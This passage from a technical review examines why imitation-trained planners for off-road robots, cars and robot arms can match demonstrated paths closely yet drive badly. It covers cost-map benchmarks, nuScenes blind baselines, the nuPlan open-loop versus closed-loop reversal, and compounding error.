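Viswanath and colleagues accept that path supervision cannot separate unvisited good ground from obstacles, and they train the traversability output on other targets. Two terms only ever mark ground as good. One pulls traversability towards 1 on roads and trails from OpenStreetMap, and the other pulls it towards 0.75 on all recorded routes. Three more terms, the terrain priors, compute a target for every pixel from the lidar data:

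- The slope prior follows a bell curve. Its target is 0.84 at 15 degrees, 0.5 at 30 degrees and 0.21 at 45 degrees.
- The height prior lowers the target where the ground rises or drops abruptly, as at a cliff or ditch.
- The intensity prior uses the strength of the laser return, which is high on trails and bare ground and low on vegetation and water.

The designers gave a 30-degree slope a score of one half because wheeled vehicles begin to struggle at that angle; the score was not learned from drivers' demonstrations. Such priors are general rules about terrain, and they account for some of the consequences that distance to a recorded path omits.

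### Three measures on 356 routes

Viswanath and colleagues compared cost maps using 356 human routes, averaging 412 m, from 20 scenes held out of training. They ran A* on each map, kept four candidate routes, and scored the one closest to the driver's route. This treats all maps equally, but it picks the candidate using the driver's route, which a robot in the field does not have.

The first score is the discrete Fréchet distance between the two routes. The second, the cost ratio, divides the average cost per cell along the planner's route by the average along the driver's route, both priced by the map under test:

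$$r_c=\frac{\bar c_{\text{planner}}}{\bar c_{\text{driver}}}\qquad\qquad r_d=\frac{L_{\text{planner}}}{L_{\text{driver}}}$$

The third, the length ratio $r_d$, compares the lengths of the routes. Both ratios should be close to 1.

The cost ratio, the cost of the planner's route divided by the cost of the driver's, shows how the two routes compare on the map, which the distance between them does not. Suppose the planner stays 20 m from the driver throughout. If its ground costs about as much as the driver's, the ratio is near 1, and the routes are about equally good according to the map. If its ground costs a quarter as much, the ratio is 0.25, and the driver's choice is poor according to the map, which is a reason to doubt the map.

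A map with the same cost everywhere gets a perfect ratio. If every cell costs 0.5, the planner's and driver's routes both average 0.5, so the ratio is 1 even if the planner's route goes straight through a pond. The other two scores have to detect this failure. A partly uniform map also scores better. If the planner's cells average 0.1 and the driver's average 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. Adding 0.5 to every cell raises it to 0.67 without changing either route, so comparisons between maps depend partly on how widely each map's costs vary.

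The benchmark included a plain height map, Trailblazer, the new map, and a map from *OVerSeeC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026). OVerSeeC uses a satellite image and a written request, such as "prefer trails and avoid water", instead of learning from demonstrations. A language model extracts the terrain types, existing image models locate them, and the language model writes a program that turns them into costs.

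| Cost map | Learned from driven routes? | Fréchet distance | Cost ratio | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height map | no | 108.4 m | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Trailblazer | yes, through A* | 91.6 m | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| OVerSeeC | no | 77.5 m | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Corridor loss with priors | yes, with added terrain targets | 61.3 m | 0.93 | 0.89 |

OVerSeeC has the best length ratio, so by length alone its paths look most like the human drivers'. But its cost ratio shows that, on its own cost map, the driver's path has more than four times the cost per cell of the planner's. Viswanath and colleagues conclude that the planner cut through terrain the driver had rejected, and they call the good length ratio misleading.

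The low ratio fits that reading, but it could also mean that the map assigned too high a cost to good ground. OVerSeeC gives the highest cost to any cell that its image models leave unclassified. Rana and colleagues note that such models tend to break up thin features, so they use a lower detection threshold for them. If the models still missed a faint track, the driver's own route would get the maximum cost. Under either explanation the map and the driver disagree, and someone would have to examine the terrain along both routes to learn which was wrong. The result is not evidence against training on path similarity in either case, because this map was not trained that way.

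Trailblazer did have it, and its planner took the shortest routes of all, at 81% of the length of the drivers' routes, as one would expect from a map that assigns too low a cost to bad ground. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because Trailblazer also differs from the new map in its network, inputs and training data.

Multiplying the two ratios gives a rough estimate of the planner's total cost as a share of the driver's. A* looks for a low-cost route, so a product near 1 would mean that the driver's route already had about the lowest cost possible, which is the aim of learning costs from demonstrations. The products are about 0.83 for the new map, 0.77 for height, 0.58 for Trailblazer and 0.21 for OVerSeeC. By this measure, Trailblazer explains the drivers' routes less well than a map that simply assigns cost by height.

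The new map scores best on distance and cost ratio. Its good ratio probably does not come from a uniform map, because it assigns values close to zero to busy corridors and much higher values to quieter ones. Viswanath and colleagues add that its routes are shorter because they stay on the driver's corridor. This is hard to accept given an average Fréchet distance of 61.3 m, with a standard deviation of 14.3 m. Five pixels are roughly 4 to 9 m on the finest grids their lidar data allow, so few routes can have stayed that close from start to finish. Many may have followed the driver most of the way and then taken a different line around something.

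### What the paired routes can show

The study's ablation, which removes parts of the training to see what each contributes, uses pairs of held-out routes between the same two points. In each pair, one route follows a corridor where many recorded tracks overlap, and the other crosses ground that few people chose. A map that reflects drivers' preferences should rate the busy corridor higher.

| Training terms | Busy corridor | Alternative | Gap |
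|---|---|---|---|
| Path terms only | 0.561 | 0.542 | 0.019 |
| Path terms, mapped trails, recorded routes | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.035 |
| Path terms and terrain priors | 0.905 | 0.781 | 0.124 |
| All terms | 0.980 | 0.780 | 0.200 |

The first row probably shows what the traversability output produces without direct training, whatever the path loss taught the rest of the network. Viswanath and colleagues read it as confirmation that path supervision alone is not enough for a terrain-aware cost map, which would be direct evidence for the failure described in the previous section. But the numbers in the table come from the traversability output, and in the first variant every loss term acts on the path output, so the traversability output seems to have received no direct training. Its last layers would then have stayed close to their random starting values, and the function that maps the output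 to between 0 and 1 returns 0.5 for an input of zero. Scores of 0.561 and 0.542 are about what an untrained output would produce.

The missing experiment is to train a network with a single output on the path terms alone, so that the path loss acts on the map being tested. Measuring the gap on the path output of the first variant would be easier, as it needs no new training.

The ablation does show that the added terms raise the gap more together than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with the first row, the trail and route terms alone raise it by only 0.016 and the priors alone by 0.105, but all of them together raise it by 0.181. The likely reason is that the trail and route terms only mark ground as good, which raises both kinds of route (each gained about 0.15 in the second row), while the priors provide a basis for marking some ground down.

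It is less clear how much of the final gap comes from the drivers. Busy corridors may be flatter and reflect more laser light than the alternatives. If so, the three formulas behind the priors would separate the pairs without any learning. Scoring the same routes with the formulas alone would settle this. It would also help explain the benchmark, where the winning map set its costs using the same formulas, mapped trails and a fixed value for recorded routes.

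### Field trials with and without the overhead map

Viswanath and colleagues also drove a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled off-road robot, along seven routes at two sites in Texas, at up to 2 m/s. The new map supplied waypoints, and a local planner followed them while avoiding obstacles the robot's sensors detected. The local planner also drove four of the routes without the map. The other three were too dangerous for that, partly because of quarry edges.

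On the four shared routes, the operator had to intervene twice with the overhead map and 14 times without it. The clearest case was at a levee beside a lake, where the flat ground beyond the levee was out of sight and the local planner climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to the water. With the map, the robot went around. When it later came to a heap of sand that was not on any map, it stopped, marked the place as high-cost and planned another route.

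The paper's headline result is that the robot's routes were 3.66% longer than the human driver's with the map, and 9.7% longer with the local planner alone. The distances it lists for each route give larger excesses. Over all seven routes, the robot with the map travelled 5,964 m and the human 5,506 m, an excess of 8.3%. On the four shared routes, the excess was 6.6% with the map and 12.9% without it. The map still helps, but by less in absolute terms than the difference in interventions suggests.

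On one route, the robot with the map drove 338 m, compared with 326 m for the local planner and 289 m for the human. Viswanath and colleagues attribute part of the extra distance to the map, which steered the robot around lightly wooded ground that a person would cross. They describe the map as too cautious where grass turns to brush and at the edges of drainage channels, and they attribute this to a training loss that includes no examples of unusual but passable ground. The unrepresentative sample of good ground used in training would also make the map too cautious.

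These trials show that knowing what lies beyond the sensors' range helps the robot. They do not test the path loss, because the robot never drove with a map trained without that loss or with Trailblazer's map.

### Pits, road edges and tall grass

Earlier work in inverse reinforcement learning gives clearer evidence of what a set of demonstrations does not determine. Most of this work uses the maximum entropy version, which assumes that a driver is more likely to take a route with a lower cost. Training adjusts the costs much as LEARCH does, by comparing where the driver and the planner go.

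In *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained four cost functions with this method on 320 scenes each. The input was a lidar map of cell heights, 25 m on a side. The first set of demonstrations showed normal driving on flat, straight roads, and the second showed a driver avoiding pits. For the third and fourth, the team drew routes for an imagined vehicle that could cross pits. These routes crossed pits when they blocked the way in the third set, and whenever there was one on the road in the fourth.

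On new scenes with pits, the planner drove across them when it used the flat-road costs. It also entered them with two of the other three sets of costs, and avoided them only with the costs learned from the careful driver. All four sets had learned to avoid trees and bushes. The height data included the pits, and the second set shows that the method could learn to avoid them, but the flat-road demonstrations gave it no examples of doing so. This experiment shows the same problem as the earlier gravel yard example, in which the demonstrations did not determine the cost of ground they did not cover.

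This failure does not show up in the Hausdorff distances. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 4.27 for the flat-road experiment and 4.20 for the one with the careful driver. The planner that learned to cross every pit had the lowest distance, 2.26, because it copied its demonstrator most closely.

*Robot navigation from human demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2019) shows a subtler gap. The researchers wanted a small wheeled robot to drive on the road but close to the grass, out of the way of larger vehicles. Its map recorded obstacles, road and grass, plus blurred copies of each that indicated how near the closest patch was. Six demonstrations were enough to learn a cost map that slightly favored the edge of the road. The team then tested it in a mock village not used in training, against a planner that accounted only for obstacles.

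Wigness and colleagues measured how far each planner's route was from the human route by modified Hausdorff distance, computed in one direction only. The planner with learned costs came closer than the obstacle planner at eight of nine sites. At the ninth, the robot left the road. They suspect this happened because the road was narrower and had less grass beside it. If they are right, the cost learned for the road's edge depended partly on nearby grass, and the demonstrations never showed one without the other. The learned planner's mean distance at this site was 4.17 m, against 3.22 m for the obstacle planner. The medians were 3.60 m and 3.70 m, so a report that gave only medians would have placed the learned planner slightly ahead at the site where it failed.

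The same team then collected four demonstrations of a robot sneaking along the walls of buildings, and retrained the costs in the field within hours. On one route, paths planned with the new costs were an average of 1.42 m from the human's path. The unchanged obstacle planner averaged 5.20 m on that route, up from 1.50 m in the road-edge test, because the human had a different aim. The result also supports learning from paths, since it shows that when terrain features match the task, a handful of routes can convey a preference that would be awkward to write down.

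Two maps can also match the recorded paths about equally well and still treat uncertain ground differently. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* describes an off-road vehicle that learned costs from about an hour of human driving. The best deep network had a modified Hausdorff distance of 1.794 (lower is better), 3% below the 1.847 of a simple weighted sum of features. Another version of the deep network did worse than the weighted sum, at 1.973. A map based only on which cells were occupied scored 3.220.

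The team trained 16 copies of each type of cost function. The copies' predictions agree on familiar ground but may differ elsewhere, and a risk setting determines which predictions the planner uses. At a cautious setting of 0.9, the planner averages only the highest tenth of the predicted costs, in effect the highest one or two. At 0, it averages all 16. In the sample scenes, the deep networks' costs for slopes and grass changed markedly with the setting, while the weighted sum's costs hardly changed. The path score could not reflect these changes because the team computed it using the average of all 16 predictions.

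On a 1.6 km course, the safety driver intervened seven times with the occupancy map and three or four times with the learned maps, depending on the risk setting. The cautious setting took the vehicle around grass of moderate height and the boldest took it through taller patches, but both needed four interventions. The number of interventions therefore doesn't distinguish the two styles, and which one is right depends on what is hidden in the grass.

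*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, adds information that the recorded paths lack. It trains a network to predict costs from driven routes and to fill in parts of the map that the vehicle cannot yet see. Sensor readings from later in the same drive show what those parts contain, so nobody has to label them. The network also learns a speed limit for each cell from how fast people drove there. In tests on a real vehicle, filling in the map and allowing for uncertainty together led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving. A gain this large from a more complete map suggests that missing input causes some of the errors that seem to come from badly learned costs.

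### The same shortcut from missing input

*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, November 2026) reports trials of ROAM, a navigation system for a legged robot in Switzerland. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, lists the things in view and gives each a risk between 0 and 1. A second model locates those things in the camera image, and the system overlays their risks on a height map. A navigation policy then uses the combined map to choose the robot's speed and direction. The policy was trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, with penalties for entering risky ground. Its training used no demonstrated paths or measures of distance to them.

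To test what the semantic information contributed, Miki and colleagues set every risk value to zero and gave the robot a goal about 200 m away. The robot had kept to the road with the original risk values, but now it walked straight across the grass towards the goal. Without the risk values, it also crossed the rails beside a railway and ended up in a dead end, and it left the cleared asphalt on a path through snow. Each comparison used only one run per condition, but this behaviour is expected from the design, because with all risks at zero the planner can distinguish grass, rails and asphalt only by shape, and the robot can walk on all three.

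This robot behaves like a planner that learned to head for the goal because straight lines gave a low imitation loss, but the cause and the repair are different. The robot's policy could already respond to risk, and restoring the risk values restored the behaviour without retraining. A better image would not change the behaviour of a planner whose training never rewarded it for using the camera.

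A working system can also lose this information between one model and the next. On a 10.1 km hike near Zermatt, where the robot walked autonomously 96.7% of the time, the vision-language model correctly identified a fence across the path. The second model failed to locate the fence in the image, so the risk map did not properly include it, and the robot walked into the fence.

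## Why do car planners with low path error sometimes drive badly?

Few off-road studies have let many planners drive and compared how well they drove with their path scores. Road-driving researchers often make this comparison because they can easily test dozens of planners in a simulator.

### Steering error and completed trips

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and returned a steering angle. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes. The networks differed in depth, training loss, and the amount and kind of recorded driving they learned from. The team measured each network's squared steering error on recordings, then had the network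 attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training.

The correlation between error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Networks with similar errors could drive very differently. In one pair, one network crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other completed most trips. In another pair, the networks had squared errors of 0.0065 and 0.0066 but success rates of 36% and 56%.

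Changing either the recordings or the metric raised the correlation:

| Recordings | Error measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera | squared error | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, steering disturbed at times | squared error | 0.54 |
| Three cameras | squared error | 0.77 |
| Forward camera | absolute error | 0.61 |
| Forward camera | wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
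| Forward camera | error above a set fraction of the expert's angle | 0.64 |

The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right, so their images resemble what a car would see after turning away from the road. A network's errors on those images show how well it would steer back. Forward-camera images from an expert's drive hardly test this.

Squared error was the least informative metric. On a sharp bend, a network can miss the expert's angle by several degrees and still get round, but squaring gives such frames a large weight. Squaring did help in the earlier flower-bed example, where it favoured the planner that got the rare decision right. Codevilla and colleagues compared networks that differed in one design choice at a time, which gave 12 cases over two towns. Choosing the network with the lowest squared error found the best driver in six cases, while choosing by the relative measure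 in the table's last row found it in ten.

These correlations probably understate the relation across all networks, because the team dropped the half with the worst offline scores, and a narrower range of scores usually lowers a correlation. But a developer choosing among decent planners faces the same narrow range.

The team also scored three existing networks on recordings of real driving. The networks were almost equally accurate on straight stretches, at 90.0% to 90.4%, but ranged from 32.4% to 50.7% on turns. Their overall accuracies ranged only from 78.0% to 83.3%, so they reflected little of the difference on turns.

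### Blind baselines on nuScenes

Unlike Codevilla's networks, which received images, a blind baseline is a simple planner that receives no information about the scene around the car. Researchers use it to learn how good a score is possible without that information. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built one called AD-MLP in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. nuScenes is a public collection of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Planners tested on it propose the next three seconds of driving and are usually scored by their average displacement error in metres.

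AD-MLP is a small network that takes 21 numbers as input and uses no camera or lidar data. Twelve of the numbers give the car's position and heading at four recent moments, six give its velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its average path error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading planner that uses cameras. With past positions alone, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 m, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m.

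The command contains information about the path the planner has to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" when the recorded car ended up more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds. VAD received the same kind of command, so the comparison is still fair, but the command makes the task easier for every planner.

Collision counts barely separated the planners. AD-MLP's plans collided in 0.19% of samples and VAD's in 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The counting method also drew vehicles on a grid of 0.5 m squares, so coarse that about 2% of the human drives registered as collisions. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP, their own planner, an "impractical toy" that could not drive in the real world.

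A year later, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past positions from AD-MLP's inputs because a human driver had produced them. The resulting planner, Ego-MLP, receives only ego status, which is the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and command. They used the same program to score Ego-MLP, VAD, UniAD (another planner that uses cameras) and a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

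The same paper also introduced the curb collision rate to check whether planned paths leave the road. This metric counts how often a planned path runs into the road's boundaries, which are marked on a grid of 0.1 m squares.

| Planner | Uses cameras | Planning module gets ego status | Average displacement error | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | no | speed only | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
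| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 1.93% |

The straight-ahead rule has lower displacement error than VAD and UniAD, the two camera planners without ego status, but it runs into the edge of the road more than twice as often as VAD and more than four times as often as UniAD. Straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, which favours the rule.

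A developer who chooses between planners by displacement error could discard the one that stays on the road more often. Li and colleagues trained their own camera planner to recognise map features such as lanes as well as to plan. After this change, its displacement error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, but its curb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, and on turns its rate of collisions with other road users fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

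The curb check has its own blind spot, since a plan to stand still nearly always passes it.

The blind baselines show that a planner can get a low error on nuScenes without sensing its surroundings, so a low error is not evidence that a planner uses its cameras. Proving that VAD or UniAD ignores its cameras requires different tests, which alter the trained planner's inputs.

### The nuPlan reversal

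nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, scores planners from 0 to 100 in both open and closed loop. The open-loop score rewards small errors in position and heading over the next eight seconds. For the closed-loop scores, the planner drives for 15 seconds and earns points for staying on the road, avoiding collisions that would be its fault, making progress, keeping to the speed limit and driving smoothly. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the traffic around them.

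*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces a small network called PDM-Open. Its inputs are the centreline of the lane along the route, up to 120 m ahead, and the car's own motion over the last two seconds. It has no information about other vehicles.

They compared it with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old that follows the centreline and sets the car's acceleration by

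$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left(1-\Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^{\delta}-\Big(\frac{s^*}{s}\Big)^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $a$ the acceleration limit, $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front and $s^*$ the safety margin. The exponent $\delta$, set by hand, controls how early the car reduces its acceleration as it nears its target speed. When the gap shrinks to $s^*$, the last term reaches 1 and the car stops accelerating, and at smaller gaps it brakes.

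The paper's own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, runs this rule with five target speeds and three sideways offsets. It simulates the 15 resulting plans and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PlanCNN | learned, without ego status | 64 | 73 | 72 |
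| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The planner that best predicted the human driver's path drove worse than IDM, a rule from 2000. PDM-Closed had some advantage because it chooses among plans using a function that closely resembles the benchmark's closed-loop score. IDM had no such advantage and still beat every learned planner in the comparison.

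Part of the reversal occurs because the open-loop score counts waypoints that don't affect how the car drives. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid, which uses a network to correct only the waypoints beyond two seconds in PDM-Closed's plans. The open-loop score rose from 44 to 84, while the car drove exactly as before. When they let the network correct every waypoint, the open-loop score reached 87, but the closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell to 58.

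Dauner and colleagues show a scene in which the planner that better matched the human driver's path drove worse. IDM took a different lane from the human driver but stayed on the road, so it scored poorly in open-loop evaluation and well in closed-loop evaluation. PDM-Open predicted the driver's lane correctly, but when it controlled the car, its small errors built up until the car left the road.

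### Compounding error

When a planner controls the car, each mistake affects the next plan, a problem called compounding error. A small mistake puts the car at a position or angle that the recorded driver never had, so the training data contain no example of what to do there. The next plan is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the car further from familiar situations.

Suppose a planner on the demonstrated path makes a serious mistake at a rate of $\varepsilon=0.001$ per step, and a drive lasts $T=200$ steps, or 20 seconds at ten steps a second. If it always recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.2 steps per drive off course. If it never recovers, the average is

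$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

The exact sum is about 19 steps, and for short drives it grows with the square of the length. An open-loop test would give both planners the same score.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released planners on 269 junction turns, in three simulators with scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The planners passed 36% of the turns on average. Four of them also had scores on NAVSIM, which tests single plans, and there 86% to 95% of their planned turns succeeded. One planner's plans went outside a 1 m corridor around the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when they started from the human's positions inside junctions, and in 12% when they started from positions the planner had reached by its own driving.

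Rotating a car slightly can make a planner fail a turn it normally passes. Researchers tested three planners on turns they normally passed, rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. In the direction that caused more failures for each planner, they failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs, but 5 cm is a very small shift.

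Gao and colleagues also tried to correct failed turns by rotating each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. This fixed 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed 3. A real car could not use this correction because it requires knowing the human path, but the result shows that a slight rotation was enough to fix about half of the failed turns.

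Training results also point to compounding error. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane but cannot turn at junctions. After training on human recordings, the adapted planner left the road or its route in 56 of 433 simulated scenes. The team then added training situations that the planner had reached by its own driving, most of them labelled with a path back to the lane, and these failures fell to 16. Front collisions stayed at 15, which is expected because the added training corrected only steering.

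### Telling the two causes apart

Learned shortcuts and compounding errors can lead to the same kind of crash, and a shortcut can make errors compound faster. For example, a planner that has learned to extrapolate the car's recent motion continues a slight drift to the left as if it were the start of a left turn, instead of correcting it.

Some failures cannot come from compounding errors. In an open-loop test the car never carries out a plan, so when the straight-ahead rule plans a path into a curb on nuScenes, it does so because it has no information about the road. LaWanle's comparison of starting positions shows that a planner gets worse away from the human path, but not whether this is because it relies on a shortcut or because it has never seen such positions.

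To separate the two, one can remove the suspected shortcut, add practice at recovering, and test each change with and without the other. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports these tests. The team trained planners on nuPlan by imitation alone, with maps and tracked vehicles as input instead of camera images. Some versions received the car's past motion and others only its current position and heading. For recovery practice, the team moved the car slightly off its recorded position in some examples, redrew the scene around the new position and supplied a path leading back.

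| Information about the car itself | Recovery practice | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | no | 88.99 | 65.84 |
| Past motion | yes | 89.94 | 65.14 |
| Position and heading | no | 78.92 | 71.86 |
| Position and heading | yes | 79.28 | 81.35 |

Removing past motion lowered the open-loop score by about 10 points and raised the closed-loop score by 6, as one would expect if the planner had been using past motion as a shortcut. Recovery practice added 9.5 points to the score of the planner without past motion but did not improve the planner that had it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the main problem for the planner with past motion was extrapolation, which practice did not fix. The planner without past motion scored even higher, 85.99, when its target was the driver's original path instead of a corrected one, but the team did not test this on the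 planner with past motion.

The experiment separates the effects of the two remedies more clearly than it separates the two causes. When a planner drives the car, its record of past motion includes its own mistakes, so removing that record also removes one way that errors compound.

PDM-Open shows the same pattern. Adding the car's recent motion to a version without the centreline raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score with replayed traffic from 50 to 34.

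### Plans that a controller cannot follow

A planner with low path error can also drive badly because its waypoints, though close to the human path, are too jerky for the car's controller to follow. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) smoothed the plans of two trained planners before passing them to the controller. The smoothing keeps the last waypoint fixed and adjusts the earlier ones so that they continue the car's recent motion without sudden changes.

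Smoothing UniAD's plans moved them an average of 3 cm further from the human path, yet the planner's closed-loop score rose from 27.8 to 37.3. For VaVAM, which generates its plans from random noise, smoothing moved the plans 3 cm closer and the score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. Before smoothing, 44% of VaVAM's waypoints and 16% of UniAD's broke a limit on turning or acceleration. Afterwards none did. The networks were unchanged, so the higher scores did not come from better scene understanding.

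Zhang and colleagues also found that VaVAM's plans lay closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m) than in completed drives (2.0 m). This is weaker evidence because completed drives usually last longer and may involve going around other vehicles, both of which take a car away from the recorded path.

Even a perfect copy of the human driver's path scores lower when a controller has to follow it. Cheng and colleagues fed the human's own path to nuPlan's controller on a set of difficult scenes, and the closed-loop score was 85.96, compared with 91.61 for a car that followed the path exactly.

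### When path error is informative

Displacement error can still be a better measure than error in the driving commands. Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied planners that output steering, throttle and braking. They used a simple model of a car's motion to convert those commands into waypoints, and found that waypoint errors correlated better with closed-loop success than errors in steering or acceleration did.

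Steering errors of the same average size can lead to different waypoints, depending on whether they stay on one side. If a car with 2.9 m between its axles drives at 10 m/s and steers 1 degree too far left, it is about 1.2 m off its line after two seconds. If the error instead switches between left and right every half second, the car ends up only about 0.3 m off.

The result may not hold widely, since the correlation study covers only one network design trained on two datasets in CARLA. It also fits poorly with the 2018 study, in which summing steering errors over time, weighted by speed, did not improve the correlation with success. There is better evidence that training with a waypoint loss instead of a command loss improves driving. It raised the same design's driving score from 43.6 to between 62.8 and 66.9 on ten difficult CARLA routes.

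Comparisons between different designs give less support for using path error to predict driving quality. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven planners. UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73 m, but the second-worst driving score. The planner with the best driving score had an error of 0.92 m. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, although the seven pairs it lists give about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the comparison could easily miss a moderately strong relation.

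Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo, the driverless-car company, which found that within one family of networks, closed-loop failures decrease predictably as open-loop loss decreases. So path error may be a reasonable guide when a team is enlarging a single design, but a poor one when it is choosing between designs.

The choice of scenes also affects whether path error reveals bad driving. In *DriveE2E*, whose recordings contain more varied manoeuvres than nuScenes, AD-MLP had the highest displacement error of the planners tested and also drove worst, with a success rate of 1%. AD-MLP plans without perceiving its surroundings, so it cannot score well when the right path often depends on them.

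A planner trained by imitation can still drive well. Cheng and colleagues' final planner, PlanTF, learns only from recorded paths. It receives the car's speed, acceleration and steering, but each of these is usually hidden during training, so the network cannot depend on them. On randomly chosen nuPlan scenes, PlanTF scored 87 in open loop, 86 in closed loop with replayed traffic and 81 in closed loop with reacting traffic. In the same two closed-loop tests, IDM scored 70 and 72, and PDM-Closed scored 90 and 92.

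Cheng and colleagues compared PlanTF with PDM-Closed on difficult scenes that they had picked because PDM-Closed did badly in them, which favoured PlanTF. PlanTF won by 73 to 65 with replayed traffic, which the researchers take as a sign that it copes better with unusual situations. Despite this selection, PDM-Closed won by 75 to 62 on the same scenes when the other vehicles reacted.

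## How does the failure appear in robot arms?

Researchers usually test a robot arm planner by letting the arm move, often in simulation, and counting collisions and completed tasks. They rarely score how close its path comes to a demonstration. Similarity matters mainly in training, because most learned arm planners are trained to copy an expert's next movement. Some of these planners follow roughly the right route but hit something on the way. Others, which take written instructions, repeat a movement from training even when it does not fit the instruction or the objects on the table.

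### Matching points on the arm's surface

*Motion Policy Networks* (Fishman, Murali and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to move the hand of a seven-joint arm to a target without hitting tables, shelves or drawers. The network learned from an expert, a classical planner with full knowledge of each scene, which solved 3.27 million simulated problems. The network receives the joint angles and a point cloud, which is a set of 3D points on the surfaces of the arm, the obstacles and a model of the hand placed at the target. It outputs a small change to each joint angle, the arm makes that move, and the network computes the next one.

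Training compares one step at a time:

1. The network predicts the next joint angles, and the demonstration supplies the expert's.
2. A model of the arm converts both sets of angles into positions for the same 1,024 points on its surface. Call the predicted positions $\hat x_i$ and the expert's $x_i$.
3. The imitation loss adds up the gaps between corresponding points, measured both in a straight line (L2) and along the axes (L1):

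$$L_{\text{imitation}}=\sum_{i}\big(\lVert \hat x_i-x_i\rVert_2+\lVert \hat x_i-x_i\rVert_1\big)$$

4. A collision loss checks every predicted point against every obstacle $j$. The signed distance $D_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the obstacle's surface, with a minus sign if $x$ is inside the obstacle:

$$L_{\text{collision}}=\sum_i\sum_j \max\{0,\,-D_j(\hat x_i)\}$$

The collision loss is a hinge penalty, which is zero outside an obstacle and grows with depth inside it. Computing it requires the exact obstacle shapes, which the simulator provides during training, but the finished network receives only the point cloud.

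A loss on joint angles penalizes a one-degree error equally at the shoulder and the wrist, even though the shoulder error moves a hand 80 cm away by 1.4 cm and the wrist error moves a fingertip 20 cm away by only about 3.5 mm. A loss on surface points accounts for this difference. When Fishman and colleagues trained with a loss on joint angles instead of surface points, the success rate barely changed (94.56% instead of 95.33%), but the arm hit the scene in 2.39% of test problems instead of 0.89%.

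The imitation loss still measures geometric similarity, so it can be low even when the arm makes a small contact that causes the motion to fail. Suppose the expert's fingertip passes 3 mm above a shelf. Placing the whole arm 5 mm too high or 5 mm too low gives the same loss, but the lower position puts the fingertip 2 mm into the shelf. Because the loss is a sum over points on the arm, it can even be lower for a collision than for a harmless error. If a slight turn of the wrist lowers only the 20 points on the fingertip by 5 mm, the loss rises by 0.2 m, whereas placing the whole arm 1 mm too high raises it by about 2 m.

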